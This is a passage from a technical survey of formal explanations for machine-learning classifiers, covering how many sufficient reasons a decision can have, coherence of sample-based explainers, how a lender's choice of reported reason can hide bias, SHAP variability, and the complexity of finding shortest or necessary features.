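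| Study | Network | Confidence to keep | Overlap allowed | Average regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues | VGG | 90% | none | 1.87 |
| Shitole and colleagues | VGG | 90% | one patch | 4.51 |
| Shitole and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90% | none | 1.73 |
| Shitole and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90% | one patch | 3.41 |
| Jiang and colleagues | thirteen networks | 90% | any | 6.76 to 12.59 |
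| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90% | none | about 1.7 |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet-50 | same top class only | none | about 3.4 |

The last two averages are calculated from published counts of ImageNet images with one region, two regions and so on. Of the 3,923 images, 48 per cent had at least two separate regions under the 90 per cent requirement, and 92 per cent did when the network only had to choose the same class. Relaxing the requirement doubled the average for the same network and images. Shitole and colleagues found a similar effect when they allowed regions to share a single patch.

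Their averages for VGG are too uncertain to justify the decimal places, because two of the reported results are inconsistent. They report that the most common number of non-overlapping regions was two, but another table in the paper shows only one for 79 per cent of images in the same search. The ResNet-50 average of 1.73 does agree with the 1.7 that Chockler and colleagues obtained with a different search.

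Training also affects the number. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, an older ResNet-50 averaged 6.76 regions per image, while three variants trained with newer ways of altering the training images averaged between 9.52 and 11.01. LeViT-256, which was trained partly to imitate another network, had the highest average, 12.59.

Some of the extra regions expose mistakes that a single explanation could miss. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labels "racket". Two of the regions they found include part of the racket. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence is slightly higher for the shorts than for either of the other regions.

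### Masking does not give the same guarantee

A sufficient reason fixes the class for every possible setting of the other pixels, whereas a masking test tries only one or a few. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example of the difference in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet-50 labels a photograph "ladybug", and gives the same label when all but a small region is masked. But uncovering a few more pixels (ten according to the caption, twenty according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, so the region was not sufficient even though it had passed the masking test.

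Carter and colleagues found a related problem with a handwritten 9. As they hid more pixels, the network's confidence fell below the pass mark and later rose above it again, so a smaller set of visible pixels passed after a larger one had failed. This can't happen with sufficient sets, because adding features never breaks the guarantee. Since confidence can recover as pixels are hidden, a set that fails when any single pixel is removed may still contain a smaller set that passes.

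The two tests can give explanations of very different sizes. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares them on MNIST digits with a small convolutional network. The abductive explanations typically covered large connected areas of the digit. The sets that only had to preserve the network's class and confidence used about 8 to 16 of the 784 pixels (1 to 2 per cent).

The number of separate regions that pass a masking test can be lower than the number of sufficient reasons, because it leaves out overlapping variants. It can also be higher, since many small regions may pass even when every sufficient reason needs more than half of the image and any two sufficient reasons must therefore overlap.

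Recent work has also used concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as features instead of pixels. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) locate each concept in the network's internal representation of an image and can erase it. A set of concepts is sufficient if the class stays the same no matter which of the other concepts they erase. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. Across collections of images that the network treats alike, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images.

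Their guarantee covers erasing concepts, not arbitrary changes to the image. To avoid testing every combination, they also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original class. They report experimental support for this assumption, but the ladybug example shows that the corresponding assumption about pixels is false. They tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, so even the 2026 results are for models much older and smaller than that year's leading systems.

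## Do the reasons contradict one another?

The sufficient reasons for one decision do not contradict one another. Each lists values that the instance actually has, so all of them are true of it at the same time. This holds even when two reasons look like competing accounts because they have no feature in common, as with some of the reasons for the all-lit image.

The reasons do not contradict one another, though they can seem to if a reader takes one of them to describe the classifier's whole rule. Suppose a lender's classifier grants a loan to anyone who has a high income or is a man, and a man with a high income applies. The decision has two sufficient reasons, {income} and {sex}. The first means that, given his income, his sex could not have changed the decision. It does not mean that sex plays no part in the rule. The second means that, given his sex, his income could not have changed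 the decision.

The word "because" makes this harder to see, since it suggests a single reason. Darwiche and Hirth use the word only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. In their college example, Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has not applied before and has no work experience. Her exam and grades together are the only sufficient reason for her admission, so she was admitted because of them. Greg's admission has two sufficient reasons, so under their definition neither can complete the sentence "Greg was admitted because...".

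Each reason for a decision could be presented as the explanation, but the reasons can't be inconsistent with one another. Inconsistency can arise between explanations of different decisions.

### When explanations for different classes clash

No input can satisfy both a sufficient reason for class 1 and a sufficient reason for class 0, because the classifier would have to put it in both classes. Cooper and Amgoud call this property *coherence*. An explanation method is coherent if no possible input satisfies both an explanation of one instance and an explanation of another instance with a different class. In their example of a violation, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

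Methods that look only at a sample of inputs can produce such clashes. They accept a set of features as an explanation if every input in the sample that matches the instance on those features gets the same class. This check is quick for any classifier, even one whose workings are hidden, whereas checking every possible input is often infeasible. Cooper and Amgoud give a sample of four second-hand cars:

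| Car | Engine power | Colour | Equipment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | white | high | expensive |
| 2 | high | white | medium | expensive |
| 3 | medium | red | low | not expensive |
| 4 | high | blue | low | expensive |

Every car with a powerful engine is expensive, so {power} passes as an explanation for car 1. The only red car is not expensive, so {colour} passes as an explanation for car 3. But a powerful red car would satisfy both explanations, and the classifier can assign that car only one class, so at least one of the two is not a sufficient reason.

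In this sample, a method could avoid the clash by always choosing power, since no engine has both high and medium power. No such policy works for every sample. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that a sample-based method can't meet four requirements at once: each explanation consists of the instance's own feature values, every instance gets at least one explanation, the explanations are coherent, and none contains a feature that is superfluous judging by the sample. Four inputs with three on/off features are enough to show why:

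| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | on | off | off | 1 |
| b | off | off | on | 1 |
| c | off | on | on | 0 |
| d | off | off | off | 0 |

Inputs a and d differ only in feature 1, so any explanation of a must include it. Feature 1 alone is enough, because no class 0 input in the sample has it on. So {1} is the only explanation of a without superfluous features. Inputs c and b differ only in feature 2, and the same argument shows that {2} is the only such explanation of c. An unseen input with both features on satisfies both explanations, and the method could not have returned different ones.

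A sample-based method therefore has to give up one of the requirements. Some earlier methods stayed coherent by sometimes returning no explanation. Amgoud and colleagues introduce the first methods that are coherent and always return an explanation, but their explanations may include features that the sample doesn't justify keeping.

### Who chooses the reason?

Sufficient reasons that hold for every possible input don't have this problem, but when a decision has several, whoever sets the deletion order chooses which one is reported. If the lender's program tries to remove sex before income, it reports {income} to the man with the high income. That reason is correct, but it hides the fact that his sex would also have been enough. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that banks could automatically discard any explanation that reveals an illegal use of gender in credit scoring.

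Two theorems by Darwiche and Hirth show how much a lender can hide in this way. They start from a list of protected features, which a decision should not depend on, such as sex or ethnicity. A decision is *biased* if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. The theorems are:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.
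- A classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

The lender's rule has four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high income | grant | {income}, {sex} | no |
| Woman, high income | grant | {income} | no |
| Man, low income | grant | {sex} | yes |
| Woman, low income | refuse | {income, sex} | yes |

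The theorem about decisions is the hitting-set relationship applied to the set of all protected features.

To prove the theorem about classifiers, suppose a sufficient reason contains protected features. Without them it would no longer be sufficient, so some input matches the rest of the reason but gets a different class. Giving that input the protected values listed in the reason restores the original class. The input's two versions differ only in protected features but get different classes, so the classifier is biased. The converse holds because every sufficient reason for a biased decision contains a protected feature.

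A lender who tries to remove the protected features first will always get a sufficient reason without them if one exists. By the theorem about decisions, one exists exactly when the decision is unbiased. The lender can therefore hide a biased classifier, but not a biased decision, by choosing which sufficient reason to report. For example, the man with the high income may never learn that the rule favours men, but the refused woman's only sufficient reason includes her sex.

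Darwiche and Hirth also give an example with two protected features, sex and coming from a rich hometown. A college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His sufficient reasons are {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}. He would still be admitted if either protected feature changed, but not if both did, so the decision is biased even though neither protected feature is in both reasons. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, an applicant called Luna has four sufficient reasons, and all of them include her rich hometown, so changing that feature alone would get her refused.

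The same pattern holds across all sixteen possible applicants to Bob's college. The four decisions on applicants with good grades who failed the exam are biased. Another four are unbiased but have at least one sufficient reason that includes a protected feature, and the college could instead report a reason that doesn't. The other eight have no protected feature in any sufficient reason.

One reported reason can thus prove that a decision is unbiased, if it contains no protected feature, or that the classifier is biased, if it contains one. It can't prove that the classifier is unbiased, even if the auditor tries to drop the protected features last. Suppose a lender grants loans to anyone with a high income and to men with savings. For a man with both, trying to drop savings, then income, then sex leaves {income}, although {savings, sex} is also a sufficient reason.

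These results depend on which features are on the protected list. If a postcode closely tracks ethnicity but isn't on the list, a decision that depends on the postcode can pass as unbiased.

### Contrastive explanations can hide more

The decision to refuse the woman with a low income has one sufficient reason but two contrastive explanations, {income} and {sex}. The lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning her sex. A single contrastive explanation can therefore hide bias in the decision it explains, which a sufficient reason cannot do.

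Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this kind of selection in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation is like a contrastive one, but it also gives the new values that would change the decision. The paper defines cherry-picking as reporting any explanation other than the top one in a ranking fixed in advance. But a lender can look at the candidates first and then announce a ranking that suits it.

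In one example, a woman on a temporary contract is refused a loan, and the refusal has five possible counterfactual explanations. Ranking them by the number of changed features puts a change of income and gender first. Ranking them by a standard measure of distance puts a change of income, contract and age first, by 1.025 to 1.044. Both rankings seem reasonable, but only the first has a top explanation that shows gender played a role in the refusal.

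Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could have trouble detecting cherry-picking even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary variation between valid explanations often affected the usual quality measures more than deliberate selection did. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than detection afterwards. For sufficient reasons, the equivalent would be to fix the deletion order in advance, though that order could still favour the lender.

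### Changing explanations from SHAP and from retrained models

People also complain about "multiple explanations" when the software gives a different answer each time they run it, but this is a different problem. SHAP, a widely used method, scores each feature by its contribution to the model's output. Exact scores usually take too long to compute, so the software estimates them from samples, which can differ between runs.

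In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show a refused loan application for which two SHAP runs on the same model gave completely different top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. The other listed savings, the status of the checking account and credit history. They also ran SHAP five times for each applicant in a larger credit dataset, using a neural network and 100 randomly chosen comparison cases per run. The top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. The ranking was much steadier on two smaller datasets, where the same feature came first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

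For a fixed model and a fixed set of comparison cases, the exact SHAP scores are unique, so more computation can in principle remove the variation. The all-lit image has 59,049 sufficient reasons however much computation is used, because all of them are exactly correct. Rerunning the software may not reveal the others, since deletion in a fixed order returns the same reason every time.

SHAP's output can be stable without being accurate. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random comparison cases with a few cluster averages made the results much more stable. On the larger credit dataset, however, the top three features often differed considerably from those obtained with the full training data.

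*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes how explanations, and advice on how to get a better decision, can vary between models that perform about equally well. Sufficient reasons from two such models can contradict each other, because coherence only holds within a single classifier. For example, the same income might guarantee a loan under one model and a refusal under the other.

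### How people respond

Some experiments have tested how people react to conflicting or selective explanations, but none of them gave people several sufficient reasons for one decision. In *Dissenting Explanations*, people tried to identify deceptive reviews with the help of a model. Showing them an opposing prediction and its explanation reduced their over-reliance on the model without lowering their overall accuracy. This suggests that a second explanation can make people more critical when it argues for a different answer. A second sufficient reason supports the same answer, so it might make people more confident instead.

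Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how people respond to accurate information that leaves out what matters. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants saw either basic information about the model and candidate, the same information with accuracy figures, or all of that plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. Those who saw the charts and profiles agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. No participant worked out how the model made its predictions.

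Any sufficient reason would have revealed that this model relies on a protected feature, because it uses only race and gender. For a white woman, for example, {race} and {gender} are each sufficient, so a provider free to choose between them would still have had to name a protected feature.

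## Does the shortest reason settle the choice?

A lender who sets the deletion order can choose which sufficient reason an applicant sees. A rule of always reporting a shortest reason fits the common view that simpler explanations are better, but it removes the lender's choice only when there is a single shortest reason. On the orchid tree, {1,4} has two features and {2,3,4} has three, so every program that follows the rule reports {1,4}. Other decisions have thousands of shortest reasons, and finding even one can take far more computation than deletion.

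### Finding a shortest reason

Deletion takes n calls to the checker, but a different sufficient set may be smaller than the one it returns. Finding the smallest is an optimisation problem. Brute force tests every possible set, which takes up to 2ⁿ calls. For twenty features that is over a million calls, compared with twenty for deletion.

Decision trees allow a better method. Audemard and colleagues turn the task into a partial MaxSAT problem, a standard type of problem for logic solvers. It has hard clauses, which a solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, of which it should satisfy as many as possible. The encoding has three steps:

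1. Take the clauses from the counting method, reduced to the conditions that the instance meets, as hard clauses. A solution must keep at least one feature from each.
2. For every feature, write a soft clause that asks to drop it.
3. Run the solver. The features that its best solution keeps form a shortest reason.

For the orchid (1,1,1,1), the hard clauses reduce to "keep 1 or 2", "keep 1 or 3" and "keep 4". Keeping {1,4} satisfies all of them, plus two soft clauses because it drops features 2 and 3. Keeping {2,3,4} also satisfies the hard clauses, but only one soft clause. The best solution never contains a superfluous feature, since dropping it would satisfy one more soft clause. To find another shortest reason, the program excludes the one just found, fixes the size and runs the solver again.

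The solver looks for a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. For a decision tree, a program can read these explanations off the leaves. A neural network has no leaves, but a program can collect the explanations as it goes. It computes a smallest set that hits all those found so far and uses the checker to test whether that set is sufficient. If so, the set is a shortest reason. If not, the program reduces the checker's counterexample to a new contrastive explanation and tries again.

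In the ten-group example, this search ends after at most ten counterexamples. For the rule "at least 10 of 20" with all twenty features on, it must find all 167,960 contrastive explanations. Each has eleven features and rules out only one set of nine, the features it leaves out. The search can't return a set of ten until it has ruled out every set of nine. Deletion makes twenty calls on the same decision and also returns a shortest reason, because every reason has ten features. The search spends most of its extra work proving that no shorter reason exists.

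### How the difficulty depends on the model

The 2020 work by Pablo Barceló and co-authors covered decision trees and multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks made of fully connected layers. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) added classifiers that store labelled examples and give a new input the majority class of the k closest examples, where k is a fixed odd number.

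| Model | Any sufficient reason | A shortest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, on/off features, k = 1 | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, on/off features, k = 3 or more | no polynomial method unless P = NP | second level of the hierarchy |
| Nearest neighbours, numerical features, straight-line distance | polynomial time | NP-hard |
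| Multilayer perceptron | n calls, each NP-hard | second level of the hierarchy |

The proof for k = 1 and on/off features starts from Vertex Cover, an NP-hard problem. Given points joined by lines, the task is to find the fewest points that touch every line. Barceló and colleagues build a classifier with one feature per point and explain the instance with every feature off. For each line, they store one negative example with only the features for its two endpoints on, and two positive examples, each with only one of those two features on.

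The instance is one change away from the positive examples and two from the negative ones, so its class is positive. Suppose a set of features touches every line, and those features stay off while the others vary. Each negative example has an endpoint in the set switched on, so it differs from the input there. One of its two positive companions has that endpoint off and is otherwise identical, so it is closer to the input and the class stays positive. If the set misses a line, switching on both of that line's endpoints turns the instance into a negative example, and the class changes. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it touches every line, so a fast method for finding shortest reasons would also solve Vertex Cover quickly.

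The construction also shows that deletion can return a reason much longer than the shortest one. Suppose lines join point 1 to each of points 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are no other lines. The sufficient reasons are {1} and {2,3,4,5}. Deletion returns the longer one if it tries removing feature 1 first. With a hundred outer points instead of four, the same first step would lead to a reason with a hundred features when one is enough.

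For some models, even a nearly shortest set is hard to find. Bassan and colleagues prove this for neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest size. This holds even if the free features can take their values only from one other input, rather than from their whole domains.

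These are worst-case results, and solvers are often much faster. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues report that solvers handled even NP-hard explanation problems in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In the 2021 experiments on decision trees, the median time to list all the shortest reasons for a decision exceeded one second on only two of the 90 datasets, excluding the few decisions whose lists were too long to finish.

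### How many reasons tie for shortest

The rule excludes none of the 59,049 reasons in the ten-group example and none of the 184,756 under "at least 10 of 20".

Audemard and colleagues prove that a single decision by a decision tree can also have exponentially many shortest reasons. Each branching point in their tree tests a different feature, and the instance has every feature on. If a tested feature is on, the path continues to the next level. If it is off, the tree tests one substitute feature, which alone decides the class. A sufficient reason must therefore contain either the main feature or its substitute at every level, plus the feature at the end. With n features, there are (n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^((n−1)/2) reasons, all of the same length.

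The theorem as printed gives the number as 2^√(n−1), but its proof gives 2^((n−1)/2). The smallest case, with three features, confirms the proof's version, since there are two reasons, {1,3} and {2,3}, and the printed formula gives about 2.7.

The number of shortest reasons depends on the shape of the tree. With 31 features, this lopsided tree gives 32,768 reasons, all tied for shortest. The complete tree with the same number of features gives 1,806 reasons for the instance with all features on, but only two are shortest. One consists of the five features on the instance's path, and the other replaces the fourth of these with a feature from the bottom row.

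Trees trained on real data were somewhere in between. Audemard and colleagues listed the shortest reasons for up to 1,000 decisions per dataset, stopping at 10,000 reasons per decision.

| Dataset | Features in a shortest reason, median | Shortest reasons, median | Shortest reasons, largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| contraceptive | 11 | 2 | 48 |
| recidivism | 13 | 2 | 144 |
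| bank | 13 | 4 | 168 |
| lending loan | 16 | 3 | 192 |
| adult | 16 | 3 | 256 |
| spambase | 15 | 4 | 384 |
| bank marketing | 14 | 8 | 432 |
| mnist38 | 19 | 32 | 3,072 |
| christine | 12 | 2 | 4,096 |
| farm-ads | 20 | not reported | over 10,000 |
| mnist49 | 22 | not reported | over 10,000 |

Keeping only the shortest reasons cuts the median number per decision from 4.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 for lending loan and from nearly fifteen million to 32 for mnist38. A typical decision still has more than one shortest reason on every dataset with a reported median. Few decisions had more than 10,000 (5 of 1,000 for farm-ads and 16 of 1,000 for mnist49), so the missing medians can't be above 10,000.

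Asking for a shortest reason hardly shortened the explanations. Deletion and the MaxSAT method gave the same median length on eleven of the twelve datasets, and on recidivism the medians were 14 for deletion and 13 for MaxSAT. One likely cause is that deletion started from only the features on the instance's path. In the complete tree with 31 features, deletion always gives a reason with five features if it starts from the path, but can give one with sixteen if it starts from all 31. On these datasets, then, the main benefit of asking for a shortest reason was that it left fewer candidates.

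### What a shortest reason can hide

In the variant of the ten-group example where an extra pixel s is sufficient on its own to determine the decision, {s} is the only shortest reason. Reporting the shortest reason therefore leaves no choice to make, but the reader learns nothing about the other thirty pixels.

The shortest reason is {s} both for an image with only s lit and for one with all thirty-one pixels lit. Switching off s changes the class of the first image, but the second changes class only if s and a whole group are switched off, four pixels in total. Someone who sees only {s} can't tell whether the decision depends on that pixel or whether other pixels would be enough without it.

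The rule doesn't stop a lender from hiding bias either. If the lender favours men with savings, a man who has both savings and a high income is given {income} instead of the longer {savings, sex}, so he isn't told about the bias. If the lender favours all men, {income} and {sex} are equally short, so the lender can still choose to report {income}.

The length of a reason, like the number of reasons, depends on how someone divides the input into features. Suppose the orchid data combined leaves and flower size, now features 2 and 3, into one column. The reason {2,3,4} would then have two features, the same as {1,4}, and the orchid would no longer have a unique shortest reason, even though the plant and the classifier had not changed.

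A better argument for short reasons applies when all features are on/off. Each extra feature in a reason halves its coverage, the share of possible inputs it applies to. In the extra-pixel variant, {s} covers half of all possible images, while each ten-pixel reason covers one in 1,024. So a shortest reason is also one of the most general. This no longer holds when features have different numbers of possible values. A reason that fixes one feature with a hundred values covers 1 per cent of inputs, while a longer reason that fixes two on/off features covers 25 per cent.

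### Progress on neural networks and linear models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent programs for neural networks weaken the guarantee to make it feasible to compute. They let the free features move only a small distance, called the radius, from their actual values, so the class might still change beyond that distance. A smaller radius can also make the reason smaller, and with a small enough radius even the empty set is normally sufficient. Sizes from studies with different radii are therefore not comparable.

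*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up deletion by first checking each removal on a small, simplified network. If the removal passes, the program drops the feature. If it fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network and keeps the feature if the class changes there too. Otherwise, the program makes the simplified network a little larger and repeats the check.

The result is the same set that ordinary deletion would give, so it has no superfluous features but may not be the shortest. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to under three hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the program's sets averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion. Sets from interrupted runs are sufficient but may contain superfluous pixels.

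*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Its program calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another class. If the limits for a batch add up to less than the network's margin, the program can free the whole batch. Checking the pixels separately wouldn't be safe. For example, if the rule is "A or B" and both are on, the program can free either one, but not both. After each batch, it recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free.

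Because the limits are conservative, FAME alone may keep pixels that an exact checker would drop. A final run of VERIX+, an older program that does deletion with an exact checker, removes them. The table gives the average number of pixels kept and the average time.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
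| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

On the convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME alone gave smaller sets than VERIX+, although only VERIX+ guarantees that every pixel is needed. On the fully connected network, FAME gave larger sets, and the final run barely reduced them. Evidently, we can infer little about a set's size from its having no superfluous features.

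Neither program searches for the smallest set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, search for it in neural additive models, where the search is much easier. These models have a separate small network for each feature and add up the networks' outputs. With two classes, the model predicts class 1 if the total is at least zero.

For an input in class 1, the program calculates how far each feature's contribution could fall within the radius. It sorts the features by this possible fall, largest first, and fixes the fewest from the top that keep the worst-case total at zero or above. No smaller set can work, because swapping a fixed feature for one with a smaller possible fall lowers the worst-case total. Because the features are sorted, the program can find the cut-off by binary search, which takes about log₂ n checks of the full model.

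On a breast cancer dataset, the shortest sets averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find, while deletion in a fixed order produced sets that averaged 16.6 features and took 635 seconds. On a credit dataset, deletion did almost as well when it first tried to drop the features that affected the output least, averaging 3.82 features compared with 3.76 for the shortest sets. On HELOC, a second credit dataset, the new method took 318 seconds, compared with 146 or 250 for deletion, depending on the order, but its sets were much smaller.

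Several sufficient sets may tie for shortest, and sorting makes the program return the one that leaves the most room before the class could change. That is a sensible way to break ties, but it fails when features have equal effects. For example, "at least 10 of 20" is an additive rule with 184,756 reasons when all twenty features are on, and sorting gives no basis for choosing among them.

Linear models are simpler still, because each feature contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) find shortest reasons for linear models with a reject option. These models assign a class if the score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and otherwise return no class. The paper's guarantee is the strict one, because it covers every value in each feature's domain.

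When the model gives a class, sorting is enough. Suppose the score is above the upper threshold. With a set S fixed at its actual values, the lowest possible score is

> b + (sum of wⱼvⱼ for j in S) + (sum of mⱼ for j not in S),

where b is a constant, wⱼ is the weight of feature j, vⱼ is its actual value and mⱼ is the smallest contribution it could make. Fixing feature j raises this lowest score by wⱼvⱼ − mⱼ. The program fixes the features with the largest gains until the lowest score reaches the threshold.

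A rejected input's score has to stay between the two thresholds. Fixing one feature may stop the score from rising too far, while fixing another may stop it from falling too far, so a single ranking of the features no longer works. Fernandes and Rocha instead give each feature a variable that is 1 if the reason includes it and 0 if not. An integer-programming solver minimises the sum of these variables while keeping the highest and lowest possible scores within the thresholds.

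Even a shortest reason can be far too long for a person to take in. On 784-pixel images of 3s and 8s, shortest reasons averaged 253 pixels when the model gave a class, compared with 361 for an earlier method that only removes superfluous features. When the model rejected an image instead of classifying it, the averages were 533 and 573, but it rejected only three of the 41 images.

The new method took 23 milliseconds per classified image, compared with 68 seconds for the earlier one. This doesn't mean that shortest reasons are easier to find, because the earlier method calls a general-purpose solver for every feature. A linear model's worst case is a sum, and deletion could use that sum too. One result also can't be correct as reported, because the supposedly shortest reasons for rejected heart disease cases averaged 6.84 features, more than the earlier method's 6.61.

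| Method | Guarantee about size | Values of the free features |
|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | no superfluous features | within a radius |
| FAME alone | none with respect to an exact checker | within a radius |
| FAME, then VERIX+ | no superfluous features | within a radius |
| Bassan and colleagues, for additive models | fewest features | within a radius |
| Fernandes and Rocha | fewest features | whole domain |

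All the methods for neural networks depend on verifiers, which Bassan and colleagues acknowledge do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Preferences instead of length

The person who receives the explanation could also choose a reason by its content. They may want features they can understand, check or change. Gilles Audemard and co-authors studied preferred explanations for decision trees and random forests in a 2022 paper.

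One way to express preferences is to give each feature a weight and look for the sufficient reason with the lowest total. This needs only a small change to the MaxSAT encoding, which is to give each soft clause the weight of its feature. For example, someone who has only a photograph of the orchid can't check its fragrance, so they might give feature 1 a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. Then {1,4} totals 4 and {2,3,4} totals 3, so the method returns the longer reason. With equal weights, it returns a shortest reason. Ties are still possible, and the optimisation is at least as hard as before.

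A strict ranking of the features avoids both problems. The program runs ordinary deletion, starting with the least wanted feature and working up the ranking. It removes a feature exactly when some sufficient reason contains neither that feature nor any already removed. This always produces a single reason, after n calls to the checker.

Whoever sets the ranking still controls which reason is reported, but that person doesn't have to be the lender. Suppose again that the lender grants loans to men and to anyone with a high income. A man with a high income who ranks income last will receive {sex} as his reason.

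## What do features in every reason, or in none, tell us?

A lender could report which features appear in every sufficient reason and which appear in none, instead of choosing one reason to report. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it, *relevant* if at least one does, and *irrelevant* if none does. Each decision has only one set of necessary features and one set of relevant features, so a lender who has to report these sets can't choose between different explanations.

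The orchid's reasons are {1,4} and {2,3,4}, so feature 4 is necessary and all four features are relevant. Huang and colleagues give an example with an irrelevant feature. Their classifier assigns class 1 if features 1 and 2 are on, if 1 and 4 are on, or if 3 and 4 are on. The instance (0,1,0,0) gets class 0, and its reasons are {1,3} and {1,4}. Feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

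### What the contrastive explanations reveal

A feature i is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision, or equivalently, when {i} is a contrastive explanation. The set of all features except i is sufficient exactly when no change to i alone can change the decision. If this set is sufficient, it contains a sufficient reason without i, so i is not necessary. If it isn't sufficient, no smaller set without i is sufficient either, so every reason contains i.

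The hitting-set relationship implies that a feature is relevant exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation. Suppose a sufficient reason S contains feature i. Without i, S is no longer sufficient, so it shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C. But S with i does share a feature with C, so that feature must be i. The same argument, with sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations swapped, proves the converse.

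In the example from Huang and colleagues, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {3,4}. Feature 1 forms one by itself, features 3 and 4 appear only together, and feature 2 appears in neither.

### Why necessity is cheap to test

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, point out that this makes necessity easy to test, even for a neural network. The test needs no checker, only one run of the classifier for each other value the feature could take. For an image with 784 on/off pixels, finding every necessary pixel takes 785 runs, including one on the original image. With 256 grey levels per pixel, it takes about 200,000 runs. By contrast, deletion needs 784 calls to a checker to find a single sufficient reason.

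A feature such as exact income has infinitely many values, so we can't try them all. A decision tree compares income with only a few thresholds, so trying one value from each interval they create is enough. For neural networks, Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use a verifier to check one pixel at a time while all the others stay fixed, which usually makes each check fast.

For a decision tree, Capdevielle and Cifuentes find all necessary features in time proportional to the size of the tree plus the number of features. Only features on the instance's path can be necessary, because changing any other feature doesn't change the path. At each test on the path, the algorithm takes the other branch and then follows the instance's remaining values to a leaf. These side branches don't overlap, so the total work can't exceed the size of the tree. On the orchid tree, the path tests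 all four features, but only the side branch at feature 4 leads to class 0.

Knowing the necessary features also speeds up the search for a reason, because deletion can skip testing features it has to keep. The number of necessary features is a lower limit on the length of the shortest reason. Bassan and Katz raise this limit by also finding pairs of pixels that can change the class together, since a reason must contain at least one pixel from each pair. After an hour, the sets they had found were on average at most 1.61 times as long as the shortest reason for 100 images of digits, and at most 1.19 times as long for images of clothing.

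The chosen images were those on which the networks were least confident, where changing one pixel is more likely to change the decision. In the ten-group example, no single pixel or pair can change the decision for the all-lit image, so the method would give a lower limit of zero, although every reason has ten pixels.

### Why relevance is hard to test

To prove that a feature is relevant, it is enough to find a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when that feature is removed. Every reason inside such a set contains the feature. Finding the set is the hard part, because there can be exponentially many candidates.

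The difficulty depends on the model. The table combines results from Huang and colleagues and from Capdevielle and Cifuentes, and three of its rows need explaining. A *free binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. A *d-DNNF* is the kind of "and"/"or" circuit that D4 builds for counting reasons. A *monotonic classifier* never switches to a lower class when a feature's value rises.

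| Model | Is a feature necessary? | Is a feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | linear time | NP-hard |
| d-DNNF circuit | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| "Or" of "and"s, on/off features | polynomial time | second level of the hierarchy |
| Neural network, on/off features | two runs of the network | second level of the hierarchy |

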